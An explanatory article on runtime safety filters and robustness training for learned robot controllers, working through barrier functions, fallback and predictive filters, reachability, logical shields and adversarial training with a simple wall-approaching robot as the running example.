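# Runtime safety filters and robustness training for learned robot controllers

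## The two layers: a filter at runtime and robustness from training

A learned robot controller, also called a policy, is a neural network that maps what a robot observes to the action it takes next. Such controllers fly drones, steer four-legged robots and fold laundry. They work well in conditions similar to those they were trained in, but can fail badly when a sensor drifts or the light changes. Engineers protect against these failures in two ways. Robustness training exposes the network to disturbed inputs and surroundings before use, while its weights can still change. A runtime safety filter is a program that checks each proposed action during use, then passes, corrects or replaces it before it reaches the motors.

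Good average behaviour is not enough for a machine that moves among people. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day.

### The control loop

A robot works in a cycle. Its sensors (cameras, joint encoders, range finders) take measurements, which together form the observation. The controller computes an action from the observation, and the motors carry it out. This changes the state of the robot and its surroundings, and the sensors measure again. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, stress that this loop is closed, meaning that each action changes the observations that the next action depends on, so an early mistake can lead to later ones.

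The state is how the robot and its surroundings really are. The observation is what the sensors report. Control engineers write the two apart:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad o_k = g(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the action and $o_k$ the observation. The term $w_k$ represents everything the model leaves out, such as wind, motor wear and sensor noise. The controller computes $u_k$ from $o_k$ and never receives $x_k$.

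The effect of a gap between state and observation depends on which component uses the inaccurate value. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, showed this with a simulated robot arm. They first added random error to the hand position that the learned controller receives. Success across eight controllers barely changed, from 93.2% to 93.1%, probably because the controllers could locate the arm in the camera images. Then, with one of the eight, they added the same kind of error to the position estimate used by the low-level program that turns commands into joint motion. With 2 cm of error, success fell from 96% to 47%. A safety filter is more like the low-level program than the learned controller in this respect, because it calculates directly with a state estimate and often has no second view of the scene to correct it.

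Many recent controllers are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) limits the term to models that control the robot directly, which excludes networks that only choose from a set of ready-made skills. A VLA for robot arms usually outputs a chunk of future actions at once. As *FoveaVLA* (2026) describes, the robot can execute the first part of the chunk and then compute a new one.

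VLAs output actions in chunks partly because they run slowly. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) points out that they run at a few hertz, while robots need commands at tens of hertz. A robot controlled by a VLA therefore acts for a while on an old observation, and if somebody puts a hand in its way during that time, the rest of the chunk won't account for it. To address this, Gao and colleagues describe a filter that runs faster than the controller and withholds any chunk past its expiry time unless a fresh check clears it.

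### How controllers learn

In reinforcement learning, the controller acts, usually in simulation, and a reward function scores the results. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to favour actions that lead to more total reward. Zongo and Wei used such a controller for small delivery drones in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026). Each drone can slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The reward penalises coming within 100 m of another drone and favours finishing the route efficiently. After millions of simulated interactions, the drones almost never came too close as long as their satellite positions were accurate.

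Training maximises average reward over many runs, so a penalty for collisions makes them rarer but does not rule them out. The controller also adapts to whatever the simulator contains, so if engineers add sensor noise or a safety filter, it learns to operate with that present.

Imitation learning starts from demonstrations, often recorded while a person steers the robot remotely. The network learns to reproduce the demonstrator's action for each recorded observation. Developers commonly build a VLA by taking a network already trained on images and text from the web, adding a part that outputs actions, and training the whole on demonstrations. According to Kadam and Parsa, one well-known VLA, π0, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Some developers then improve the trained network with reinforcement learning on real robots.

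The weakness of imitation is that demonstrations mostly contain states that a competent operator visits. A small error takes the robot slightly outside those states, where the network has fewer examples and may make a larger error. For this reason, Gao and colleagues warn that a low error on recorded demonstrations does not guarantee success once the robot leaves the recorded paths. Engineers call the general problem distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use.

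### Where each layer acts

Robustness training changes the controller's weights before the robot is deployed. Engineers may randomly vary physics, noise or appearance in simulation (domain randomisation), or train against the most harmful disturbances within a stated limit (adversarial training). The weights then stay fixed. Any protection this provides is part of the network, so it needs no extra computation at runtime.

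A safety filter acts on a controller's commands without changing its weights. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, divide it into a monitor, which determines whether the proposed action is safe, and an intervention scheme, which changes the action if it is not. Both rely on a fallback controller, a simpler or specially trained controller that can keep the robot safe from its current state. Other authors call this arrangement a shield or run time assurance. Engineers can add a filter to a network that is already trained. For example, *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) places a shield beside a pretrained VLA "without changing its weights".

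The filter must keep the robot inside a safe set, the states from which it can remain free of failure for as long as required. Checking whether the robot has already failed would be too late, because failure can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a drone may be flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it, even though it has not hit anything yet. Barrier functions are one common way to keep the robot inside the safe set.

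The layers also differ in how strongly they guarantee safety. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels: a method may encourage the robot to respect a safety constraint, ensure that it does so with a stated probability, or ensure that it always does. Robustness training mostly reaches the first level and sometimes the second. Filters aim for the second or third, with a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee of safety under listed assumptions.

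Könighofer (2026), in *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, names an accurate model of the environment as the central assumption of shielding. Gao and colleagues add a fresh estimate of the state with a justified bound on its error, and a safe action that the robot can still carry out in time. If one of these conditions fails, the certificate is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to the robot.

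### A robot and a wall

A very simple robot makes the problem concrete. It drives straight at a wall and must stay at least 0.3 m away. The state is one number, the true distance $d$. A range sensor supplies the observation $\hat d$. The action is the speed $v$ towards the wall, which the robot holds for one time step of length $\Delta t$:

$$d_{k+1} = d_k - v_k\,\Delta t, \qquad \hat d_k = d_k + e_k$$

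$e_k$ is the sensor error. The robot fails if $d$ drops below 0.3 m. Suppose the controller was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for getting near the wall quickly, so it tends to drive fast and slow down late. A filter between the controller and the wheels can lower the speed. For simplicity, we assume the robot can change speed instantly; a heavier robot would need room to brake.

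The controller and the filter both receive $\hat d$, not $d$. Filtering would be easy if the two values were always equal.

### Four sources of trouble

They do not agree, and the reasons call for different remedies. Suppose the robot carries the £6.50 range sensor that Caroleo, Albini and colleagues (2025) tested in *Tiny Lidars for Manipulator Self-Awareness*. They mounted it on a robot arm, moved it to known distances between 20 and 800 mm from a white board, and took 100 samples at each. From 100 mm upwards, the readings scattered by about 0.6%, or roughly 5 mm at 800 mm. This scatter is random noise that changes from one reading to the next, so averaging many readings reduces it.

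The averages were wrong too. Caroleo and colleagues fitted a line to them:

$$\text{true distance} = 0.963 \times \text{reading} - 18.15\ \text{mm}$$

A reading of 800 mm thus means a true distance of about 752 mm. The 48 mm error is ten times the random scatter. Near the wall, a reading of 0.30 m means 0.27 m, and the robot has already failed. This error is a sensor bias, so averaging many readings would not remove it. It grows with distance, but it repeats at any given distance and was the same on all three sensors tested. The datasheet did not mention it. Larger, more expensive lidars can have the same defect. In *Lidar Measurement Bias Estimation via Return Waveform Modelling* (2018), maps of a tunnel bent in a direction that depended on which wall the robot had followed.

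Either layer can handle random noise. A controller trained on noisy readings can learn not to react to each reading, and a filter can keep an extra safety margin. The size of that margin follows from the error bound, which is the largest difference the method assumes between state and observation.

Calibration is the first remedy for bias, but engineers may overlook it. The filter mainly has to handle the bias that remains, and it can do so only if its error bound includes that bias. A bound of 5 mm, calculated from the scatter alone, would be useless against an error of 48 mm. Training can also help if engineers vary the offset between simulated runs, but the training has to match the fault. Cui and colleagues compared two versions of one VLA, the second with additional training on visual disturbances. After they moved the camera, the second version succeeded in 78.7% of trials, against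 59.0% for the first. When they rotated the frame in which the arm carries out its commands, a calibration fault that leaves the images unchanged, the extra training made no real difference (66.3% against 67.3%).

Changes in lighting or appearance mostly affect controllers that use cameras, though ambient light and wall colour can also disturb a range sensor. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the light in simulated table-top tasks, and success for OpenVLA, an early open VLA with one fixed camera, fell from 76.5% to 4.4%. Newer models are much less affected. On the same benchmark, *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a loss of only 0.8 percentage points for π0.5, the successor to π0, and 1.6 for the model it introduces, although a shifted camera cuts the new model's success to 9.8%.

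Robustness to changes in appearance has to come from training, because a filter cannot correct a misread image or make the robot pick up the right cup. The filter can still keep the robot from hitting a wall when the controller's output is wrong, provided that it gets its distance to the wall from a source other than the affected camera.

The last source is deliberate interference, which may use the same physical means as an accident. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) shone a simulated spotlight on the workspace of a robot arm controlled by a small VLA. On one set of tasks, the VLA succeeded 81.2% of the time in normal light and 15.4% under spotlights with random settings. They then used an optimisation program to search for the most harmful settings, and success fell to zero. Tests with random disturbances can therefore overstate a controller's safety against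 deliberate attacks. The usual training defence is adversarial training. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), such defences "embed adversarial resilience directly into the learning process".

The filter has an advantage here because it can block a dangerous motion even if no one has identified the attack. Gao and colleagues also point out that the filter has gaps. A robot may obey every limit on force and speed and still carry the cup where the attacker wants it. An attacker may also corrupt the state estimate on which the filter depends. The interference that Zongo and Wei study does this by making drones appear farther apart than they are. In the example of the robot at the wall, an attacker could do the same by choosing $e_k$ so that the wall always seems a little farther away than it is.

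### When do two layers protect better than one?

Zongo and Wei present runtime filtering as a complement to robust training because real conditions may exceed anything the training covered. Hsu and colleagues offer a theoretical case for keeping filtering and training separate. With a perfect filter, which overrides only those actions that would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set, the robot can still achieve the best task performance that safety allows. Engineers could then design the filter without considering the task and train the controller without considering safety. Hsu and colleagues call this a sort of "separation principle", but add that nobody can feasibly compute the perfect filter for most robots of practical interest.

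With the filters that people can build, the jobs of the filter and of training are not fully separate. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) observes that a filter changes how the controller interacts with its environment, so a controller trained without the filter faces a different system when deployed with it. In experiments in *FAITH* (2026), task performance dropped when the controller had not trained through the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mismatch by training a four-legged robot with a filter and keeping the same filter during deployment, but a controller trained this way may be unsafe without it.

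The safety margins from the two layers can also add up. If training has taught the wall robot to stop early because its sensor may be wrong, and the filter then subtracts the same sensor error again, the robot may halt well short of where it could safely go. We therefore need to know when the two layers add protection and when one weakens the other.

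## How a runtime filter checks and corrects an action

To keep the calculation simple, suppose the wall robot's range sensor is exact, so that $\hat d = d$. At every time step, the filter receives the state and the proposed action and checks whether the robot could still avoid failure after taking that action.

### The safe set

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the safe set from the allowed set, which contains every state in which the robot has not yet failed.

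For the wall robot the two sets are the same, namely all distances of 0.3 m or more, because it can stop instantly. Now take a heavier robot that can brake at no more than $a = 0.5$ m/s². At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/(2a)$ of room to stop, which is a full metre at 1.0 m/s. If it is 1.0 m from the wall at that speed, it will come to rest touching the wall even if it brakes at once. Its safe set consists of the states in which

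$$d - 0.3 \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

so at 1.0 m from the wall its highest safe speed is about 0.84 m/s.

A set is forward invariant under a controller if the robot never leaves the set once inside it. A filter has to produce this property. Hobbs and colleagues stress that it depends on both the robot and its controller, so a state that is safe under a controller that brakes hard may be unsafe under one that brakes gently. A set is control invariant if at least one controller whose commands the motors can carry out makes it forward invariant. The largest control invariant set within the allowed set is the most that any filter can keep safe.

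### The barrier condition

A barrier function $h$ assigns each state a number that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the wall robot, $h = d - 0.3$.

The mathematician Nagumo showed in the 1940s that, for a smooth $h$, a set is invariant exactly when $h$ does not decrease at the set's edge, where $h = 0$. This is awkward to use in a filter. The robot could drive at any speed until it reached the edge and would then have to stop dead. Forbidding $h$ to decrease anywhere would be safe but useless, since the robot could never approach the wall at all. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the compromise that engineers now use, in which $h$ may fall, but more slowly the smaller it gets:

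$$\dot h \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. (More generally, any strictly increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero can replace $\alpha h$.) If $h$ always falls as fast as the condition allows, then $h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Any other motion that satisfies the condition keeps $h$ on or above this curve, so a robot that starts inside the safe set stays inside.

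The wall robot's distance shrinks at speed $v$, so $\dot h = -v$, and the barrier condition becomes a speed limit:

$$v \;\le\; \alpha\,(d - 0.3)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second and the robot 1.0 m from the wall, the limit is 0.7 m/s. If the controller proposes 1.0 m/s, the filter lowers it to 0.7 m/s. If the controller proposes 0.5 m/s, the filter passes it unchanged until the robot is 0.8 m from the wall.

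$\alpha$ determines how early the filter acts. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the speed limit 1.0 m from the wall would be only 0.35 m/s. With $\alpha = 5$, the filter would allow a proposed speed of 1.0 m/s until the robot was 0.5 m from the wall, and would then have to slow the robot much more sharply.

The condition also makes a robot outside the safe set move back toward it. If something pushes the robot to 0.2 m, then $h = -0.1$ and the speed limit is $-0.1$ m/s, so the robot has to back away. Ames and colleagues point out that this matters in practice because noise and modelling errors can force a real robot out of the set.

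A digital filter does not act continuously. It chooses an action, the robot holds it for a time $\Delta t$, and the filter chooses again. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, relate the continuous condition to its step-by-step form:

$$h_{k+1} \;\ge\; (1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)\,h_k$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second and $\Delta t = 0.1$ s, $h$ must keep at least 90% of its value at each step. If the controller of a robot driving toward a wall always proposes 1.0 m/s, the filter would slow the robot to 0.70, then 0.63, then 0.57 m/s, and after one second the robot would be 0.54 m from the wall. $\alpha\,\Delta t$ must not exceed 1. With $\alpha = 20$, the filter would permit 14 m/s at 1.0 m from the wall, and a robot moving at that speed would hit the wall before the next check.

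For the wall robot, the two forms give the same speed limit because $h$ is linear in distance. When $h$ is curved, as around a round obstacle, they differ by an error that shrinks faster than the time step. Yang and colleagues consider steps of 0.01 s or less typically short enough to use the continuous condition directly. Even with steps this short, the step-by-step form applies only at the moments when the filter checks, so the robot could in principle leave the set briefly between checks.

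### Finding the nearest safe action

Most robots have several motors, so many actions may satisfy the barrier condition. The filter then picks the one closest to the controller's proposal. For a large class of robots, the action enters the equations of motion linearly:

$$\dot x = F(x) + G(x)\,u$$

$F$ describes how the state would change with no action, and $G$ describes the effect of the action $u$. By the chain rule, $\dot h$ is then also linear in $u$, and the barrier condition takes the form $a^\top u + b \ge 0$, where

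$$a = G(x)^\top \nabla h(x), \qquad b = \nabla h(x)^\top F(x) + \alpha\, h(x)$$

If the controller proposes $u_{\text{nom}}$, the filter solves

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^\top u + b \ge 0$$

This is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. With one constraint and no limits on the motors, the answer is a formula:

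$$u^* = u_{\text{nom}} + \frac{\max\!\big(0,\; -(a^\top u_{\text{nom}} + b)\big)}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\; a$$

The numerator measures how far the proposed action violates the condition. If there is no violation, it is zero and the action passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter moves the action just far enough to satisfy the condition, in the direction that raises $h$ most effectively. For the wall robot at 1.0 m, $a = -1$ and $b = 0.7$. A proposed speed of 1.0 m/s violates the condition by 0.3, so $u^* = 1.0 - 0.3 = 0.7$, as before. If the robot could also move sideways and the controller proposed 1.0 m/s towards the wall and 0.6 m/s along it, the filter would reduce the speed towards the wall to 0.7 m/s and leave the sideways speed unchanged.

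With several obstacles or limited motors, the formula no longer applies in general and the filter has to solve the program numerically.

Choosing the nearest safe action can keep the robot from ever reaching its goal. If the goal lies directly behind a pillar, the controller may keep driving the robot straight at the pillar while the filter keeps cancelling the motion, so the robot stands still permanently. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies these unwanted resting points and cases where the filtered robot circles endlessly. The safety certificate does not rule out either outcome, because the robot remains safe in both.

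A different problem appears with the heavier robot, whose action is an acceleration. If we keep $h = d - 0.3$, then $\dot h = -v$, which does not contain the acceleration at all. In the formula above, $a$ would be zero. According to Ames and colleagues, this happens with most safety constraints on robots. One remedy is to limit the second derivative of $h$ as well, and they show a simulated two-legged robot that places its feet on stepping stones in this way. For the heavier robot it is simpler to build the braking distance into the barrier:

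$$h = d - 0.3 - \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}}$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the strongest braking available. Full braking now keeps $h$ constant, so inside the safe set there is always at least one action that satisfies the condition. For an arm with seven joints or a walking robot, nobody can usually write down such a formula, and the other filter designs are mostly ways around this difficulty.

### Switching to a fallback controller

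The Simplex design either accepts the proposed action or replaces it entirely. The filter uses a model to predict the next state under the proposed action. If that state lies in the safe set, the action passes. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts instead. Engineers must work out the safe set beforehand, and it must be forward invariant under the fallback controller, meaning that the controller keeps the robot in the set once it is there. If the model is also correct, a robot that starts in the set never leaves it, because the filter passes only actions that keep it inside.

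With stopping as its fallback, the wall robot would drive at 1.0 m/s up to the 0.3 m line and then stop at once. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such abrupt interventions can wear out motors and are unpleasant for passengers. The robot may also switch repeatedly between the two controllers. If the fallback is to reverse away from the wall, the danger passes after one step, the learned controller drives forward again, and the fallback has to take over again. Some designs therefore keep the fallback controller active until a separate release condition holds, such as the robot reaching a particular position or an operator checking it. Gao and colleagues consider rules for handing control back part of what makes switching safe.

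The harder problem is finding the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues note that methods for calculating one in advance do not generally scale to complex robots, and that the result may be far smaller than the largest possible safe set. If it is, the filter intervenes in many harmless states.

### Simulating a way out

A filter can avoid describing the whole safe set if it tests individual states as they come up. At each step it does the following:

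1. It predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to.
2. From that state, it simulates the fallback controller for a few seconds.
3. It checks that every simulated state is allowed and that the last one lies in a small set that engineers already know to be safe. For a ground robot this could be standing still, and for an aeroplane, circling at a safe height.
4. If the check succeeds, the action passes. If it fails, the fallback controller takes over.

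The robot therefore never takes a step without a tested escape route. If a new route fails the check, the robot can still follow the last one that passed. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the fallback controller does not have to be trustworthy, and could even be a neural network, because the simulation tests each route the controller produces.

The prediction becomes more sensitive to noise and model error the further ahead the filter simulates. The filter also checks only a finite number of points along the simulated route, so it could miss a thin obstacle between two of them.

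Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) identify another drawback in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. The filter tests whether the robot could escape, not whether the controller's own plan is dangerous, so it may interrupt a safe plan. They compared three such filters in simulation. Model predictive shielding follows the four steps above. Backup CBF uses the simulated escape route to build a barrier condition and then solves a quadratic program. Gatekeeper also tests later switching times by checking whether the robot could follow its controller for one, five or ten more seconds and still escape.

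In one test, a robot had to travel down a narrow corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The robot could avoid the obstacle only by entering a pocket in the side wall. With model predictive shielding and Backup CBF, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it waited in the pocket for the obstacle's first pass, then went on to the goal. Gatekeeper left the controller in charge 87.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% for model predictive shielding and 28.8% for Backup CBF.

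These figures are averages over five runs, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to other settings. The direction of one comparison is better supported, because Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the controller in every state where model predictive shielding does. But gatekeeper has to simulate the controller's future behaviour, up to ten seconds in the corridor, while model predictive shielding needs only the action already proposed. That simulation would be difficult for a VLA, since its later actions depend on camera images that do not exist yet.

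### Planning a way out

A fixed fallback controller may fail to find an escape route even though one exists. A predictive filter searches for one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, let the filter plan a whole sequence of $N$ actions at each time step. The plan must respect the limits on states and motors and must end in a small set known to be safe. Among all such plans, the filter chooses the one whose first action is closest to the controller's proposal:

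$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \lVert u_{\text{nom}} - u_0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \;\; x_i \in \mathbb{X}, \;\; u_i \in \mathbb{U}, \;\; x_N \in \mathcal{S}$$

$\mathbb{X}$ and $\mathbb{U}$ are the allowed states and actions, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the final safe set. The robot carries out $u_0$, and then the filter plans again. If the proposal is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged, so $u_0 = u_{\text{nom}}$.

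Sometimes the filter finds no new plan, even though it found one a moment earlier. It then plans over only the steps remaining in the last valid plan, which still leads to the final safe set. Once the robot reaches that set, a simple controller designed for it takes over.

The method needs a model that is accurate over the whole plan and a computer fast enough to solve the planning problem at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger also give a version for uncertain models, which keeps the planned states further from the limits as the prediction becomes less certain and guarantees safety with a chosen probability. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warned that even small deviations from the model can leave such a filter without a solution. They therefore add a second planning problem that permits but penalizes violations of the limits. This problem always has a solution, which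 steers the robot back to states where the original filter works.

### Calculating the largest safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability addresses the safe set directly. For each state it calculates a value $V$, the smallest safety margin that the robot will encounter if it acts as well as possible from then on. Let $\ell(x)$ be the margin in state $x$, negative if the robot has failed. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the equation that $V$ must satisfy in discrete time:

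$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, \ell(x),\; \max_{u} V\big(f(x,u)\big) \Big\}$$

The future margin can be no better than the present margin or the best margin that any action can secure for the next state. A computer solves the equation by applying it repeatedly until the values settle. The states with $V \ge 0$ form the largest possible safe set. For the heavier robot approaching the wall, $V$ is the same braking-distance barrier as before, but the calculation finds it without anyone having to guess its form.

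*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) says the method handles disturbances by treating the problem as a game in which the robot maximises the margin and the disturbance minimises it. The resulting set is safe against the worst disturbance within the assumed limits.

Once $V$ is available, the simplest filter passes every proposed action while $V$ is positive and switches to the safest possible action as soon as $V$ reaches zero. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) also describes a smoother version, which picks the safe action closest to the proposed action when $V$ reaches zero.

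*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains that the computation needed to calculate $V$ grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid values for each variable, the heavier robot's two state variables require 10,000 grid points, but six would require a trillion. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, a position and a speed for each joint. Researchers therefore also use reinforcement learning to train neural networks that approximate $V$, but this gives up the exact guarantee.

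### Shields from a logical specification

Some safety rules concern sequences of events, not just distances. A rule might require a gripper to stay closed until the arm has stopped. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from rules written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic.

Their example is a tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When its valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With $\mathbf{G}$ for "always" and $\mathbf{X}$ for "at the next step", half of the valve rule reads:

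$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{closed})\big)$$

A program translates the rules into a finite diagram of states. Engineers supply a second diagram, a simplified model of everything the tank might do. The program combines the two into a game with 602 states, in which the environment picks the water flows and the controller picks the valve setting. It then finds the states from which the controller can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions certain to lead to another such state.

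The tank's shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow could add 6 litres. This limit follows from the rules without being written into them, much as the heavier robot's safe speed follows from its braking ability.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available, and that it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in the simplified model. Both results hold only while the real environment behaves as the model permits. If 3 litres a second flowed in, the shield would guarantee nothing from then on. A robot arm is harder to model because its positions and speeds vary continuously. The finite model must include everything the arm might do, yet be small enough for the program to solve the game.

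### What a certificate assumes

The proofs for all these designs depend on much the same assumptions. The first is that the filter receives the true state. Every calculation so far used the true distance $d$, and a barrier filter that receives a wrong distance enforces the wrong speed limit. Handling this error requires separate methods.

The second assumption is that the model of the robot's motion is correct. Suppose the wall robot stands on a slight slope that pushes it towards the wall at 0.05 m/s, and the filter's model leaves the slope out. If the controller always commands more speed than the filter allows, the robot will settle 0.25 m from the wall instead of 0.3 m, because that is where the filter's reverse command exactly cancels the push. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives general conditions under which a disturbed robot leaves the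 intended safe set but stays within a somewhat larger one. If engineers know a limit on the disturbance, they can include it in the barrier condition. Here that means subtracting 0.05 m/s from every speed limit, so the limit at 1.0 m from the wall drops from 0.7 m/s to 0.65 m/s.

Third, the motors must be strong enough to carry out the filter's corrections. A safe set calculated for dry ground is too large for a wet floor, where the heavier robot may brake at only half the assumed rate.

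The filter must also finish its calculation in time. If it is a tenth of a second late, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels another 10 cm. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the filters took between 1.3 and 28 milliseconds on average, with 50 or 100 milliseconds between checks. Those averages fit comfortably within the interval, but a certificate must be based on the longest possible calculation time.

Finally, a safe action has to exist. A well-chosen barrier ensures this for a single obstacle, but two valid barriers can conflict. Suppose the wall robot is 0.5 m from the wall, where its speed limit is 0.2 m/s, and a trolley approaches from behind. If a second barrier requires a speed of at least 0.4 m/s to avoid the trolley, no speed satisfies both conditions, so the quadratic program has no solution.

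### When no action qualifies

A filter needs a rule for when no command satisfies all its conditions, since the motors still have to receive some command. The mildest option is to give up part of the task. Ames and colleagues enforce a barrier condition for safety but only penalize violations of a second condition, that the robot should approach its goal. This does not help when two safety conditions conflict.

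Many filters then hand over to the fallback controller, or follow the last valid plan as Wabersich and Zeilinger do. Stopping is a common fallback for ground robots, but an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, and the trolley would hit the wall robot if it stopped. Another option is to rank the dangers. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system that deals with the most critical danger first, so it may cross the border of a no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground. They also mention research on choosing the least damaging action when a collision is inevitable. In the last two cases the original certificate no longer holds, and engineers have to decide in advance which harm is worse.

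### Certificates and certification

Hobbs and colleagues define certification as determining whether a system conforms to a set of criteria or standards for its class. A mathematical certificate may be part of the evidence, but assessors also need to know how the hardware fails, whether the software matches the mathematics, and how people will use the machine. Commercial aviation, for example, requires evidence of safety under any failure more likely than once in a billion flight hours.

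Filters may make robots with learned controllers easier to assess. Assessors can concentrate on the filter, which is usually much simpler than the network, and need not repeat the work whenever developers retrain the network. The standards body ASTM follows this approach in F3269, its first standard for run time assurance in unmanned aircraft. The original edition built on the Simplex design, and the second allowed other kinds of filter.

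The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter shows that a filter in service has to handle much that the proof does not cover. In this case, a human pilot takes the place of the controller. The system continually simulates one escape manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up at 5 g, and carries it out if the simulated path would hit the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

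Hobbs and colleagues, several of whom work on such systems, list the design requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a component it relies on has failed. A faulty navigation unit, for example, might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot must be able to interrupt the system or turn it off, and one pilot said during development that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to do so. The designers therefore measured how late pilots would pull up, and set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

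## How robustness training hardens a controller, and what it costs

A filter that interferes as little as possible leaves most decisions to the controller, so the controller still needs to handle wrong sensor readings and sudden pushes. Robustness training prepares it for these. Adversarial training is the variant with the clearest mathematical definition.

### Training against the worst disturbance

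In ordinary imitation learning, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the average loss $L$, which measures how far the network's action $f_\theta(x_i)$ for a recorded observation $x_i$ is from the demonstrator's action $y_i$. Adversarial training first adds the most harmful disturbance $\mu$ to each observation, up to a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\lVert\mu\rVert\le\varepsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\mu),\, y_i\big)$$

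One training step goes as follows:

1. The algorithm takes a batch of recorded observations and actions.
2. For each observation, it calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the observation. This gives the direction in which each pixel or sensor value would have to change to make the error larger.
3. It shifts every value by $\varepsilon$ in that direction, so $\mu = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\partial L/\partial x_i)$.
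4. It calculates the loss on the shifted observations and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Suppose a demonstrator drove the wall robot at 0.70 m/s when it was 1.0 m from the wall, and the network outputs 0.75 m/s at that distance. The network's output rises by 0.05 m/s for every extra 5 cm. With $\varepsilon$ = 5 cm, the worst reading is 1.05 m, for which the network outputs 0.80 m/s. The error doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 m/s, and the training step corrects the network at 1.05 m instead of 1.0 m.

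The shortcut in step 3 is the fast gradient sign method. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) explain in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* that developers often use it because it is fast, and that a more sophisticated version takes several smaller steps. Neither version is guaranteed to find the worst disturbance. Proving that no harmful disturbance exists within the limit is NP-hard and in practice takes far too long for networks of normal size.

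Preparing a controller for errors makes it perform worse when there are none. To stay at least 0.3 m from the wall with any sensor error up to 5 cm, the robot has to stop at a reading of 0.35 m. If the sensor is exact, the robot stops 5 cm farther away than it needs to. Researchers call the general problem the robustness-accuracy trade-off.

### False readings and real pushes

In reinforcement learning, the adversary can interfere at every step of a run. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define a state-adversarial decision process for disturbed sensors. The adversary $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with a false one from a permitted set $B(s)$. The controller $\pi$ acts on the false state, but the robot moves from the true one:

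$$a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_k)), \qquad s_{k+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_k, a_k)$$

Their example is a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

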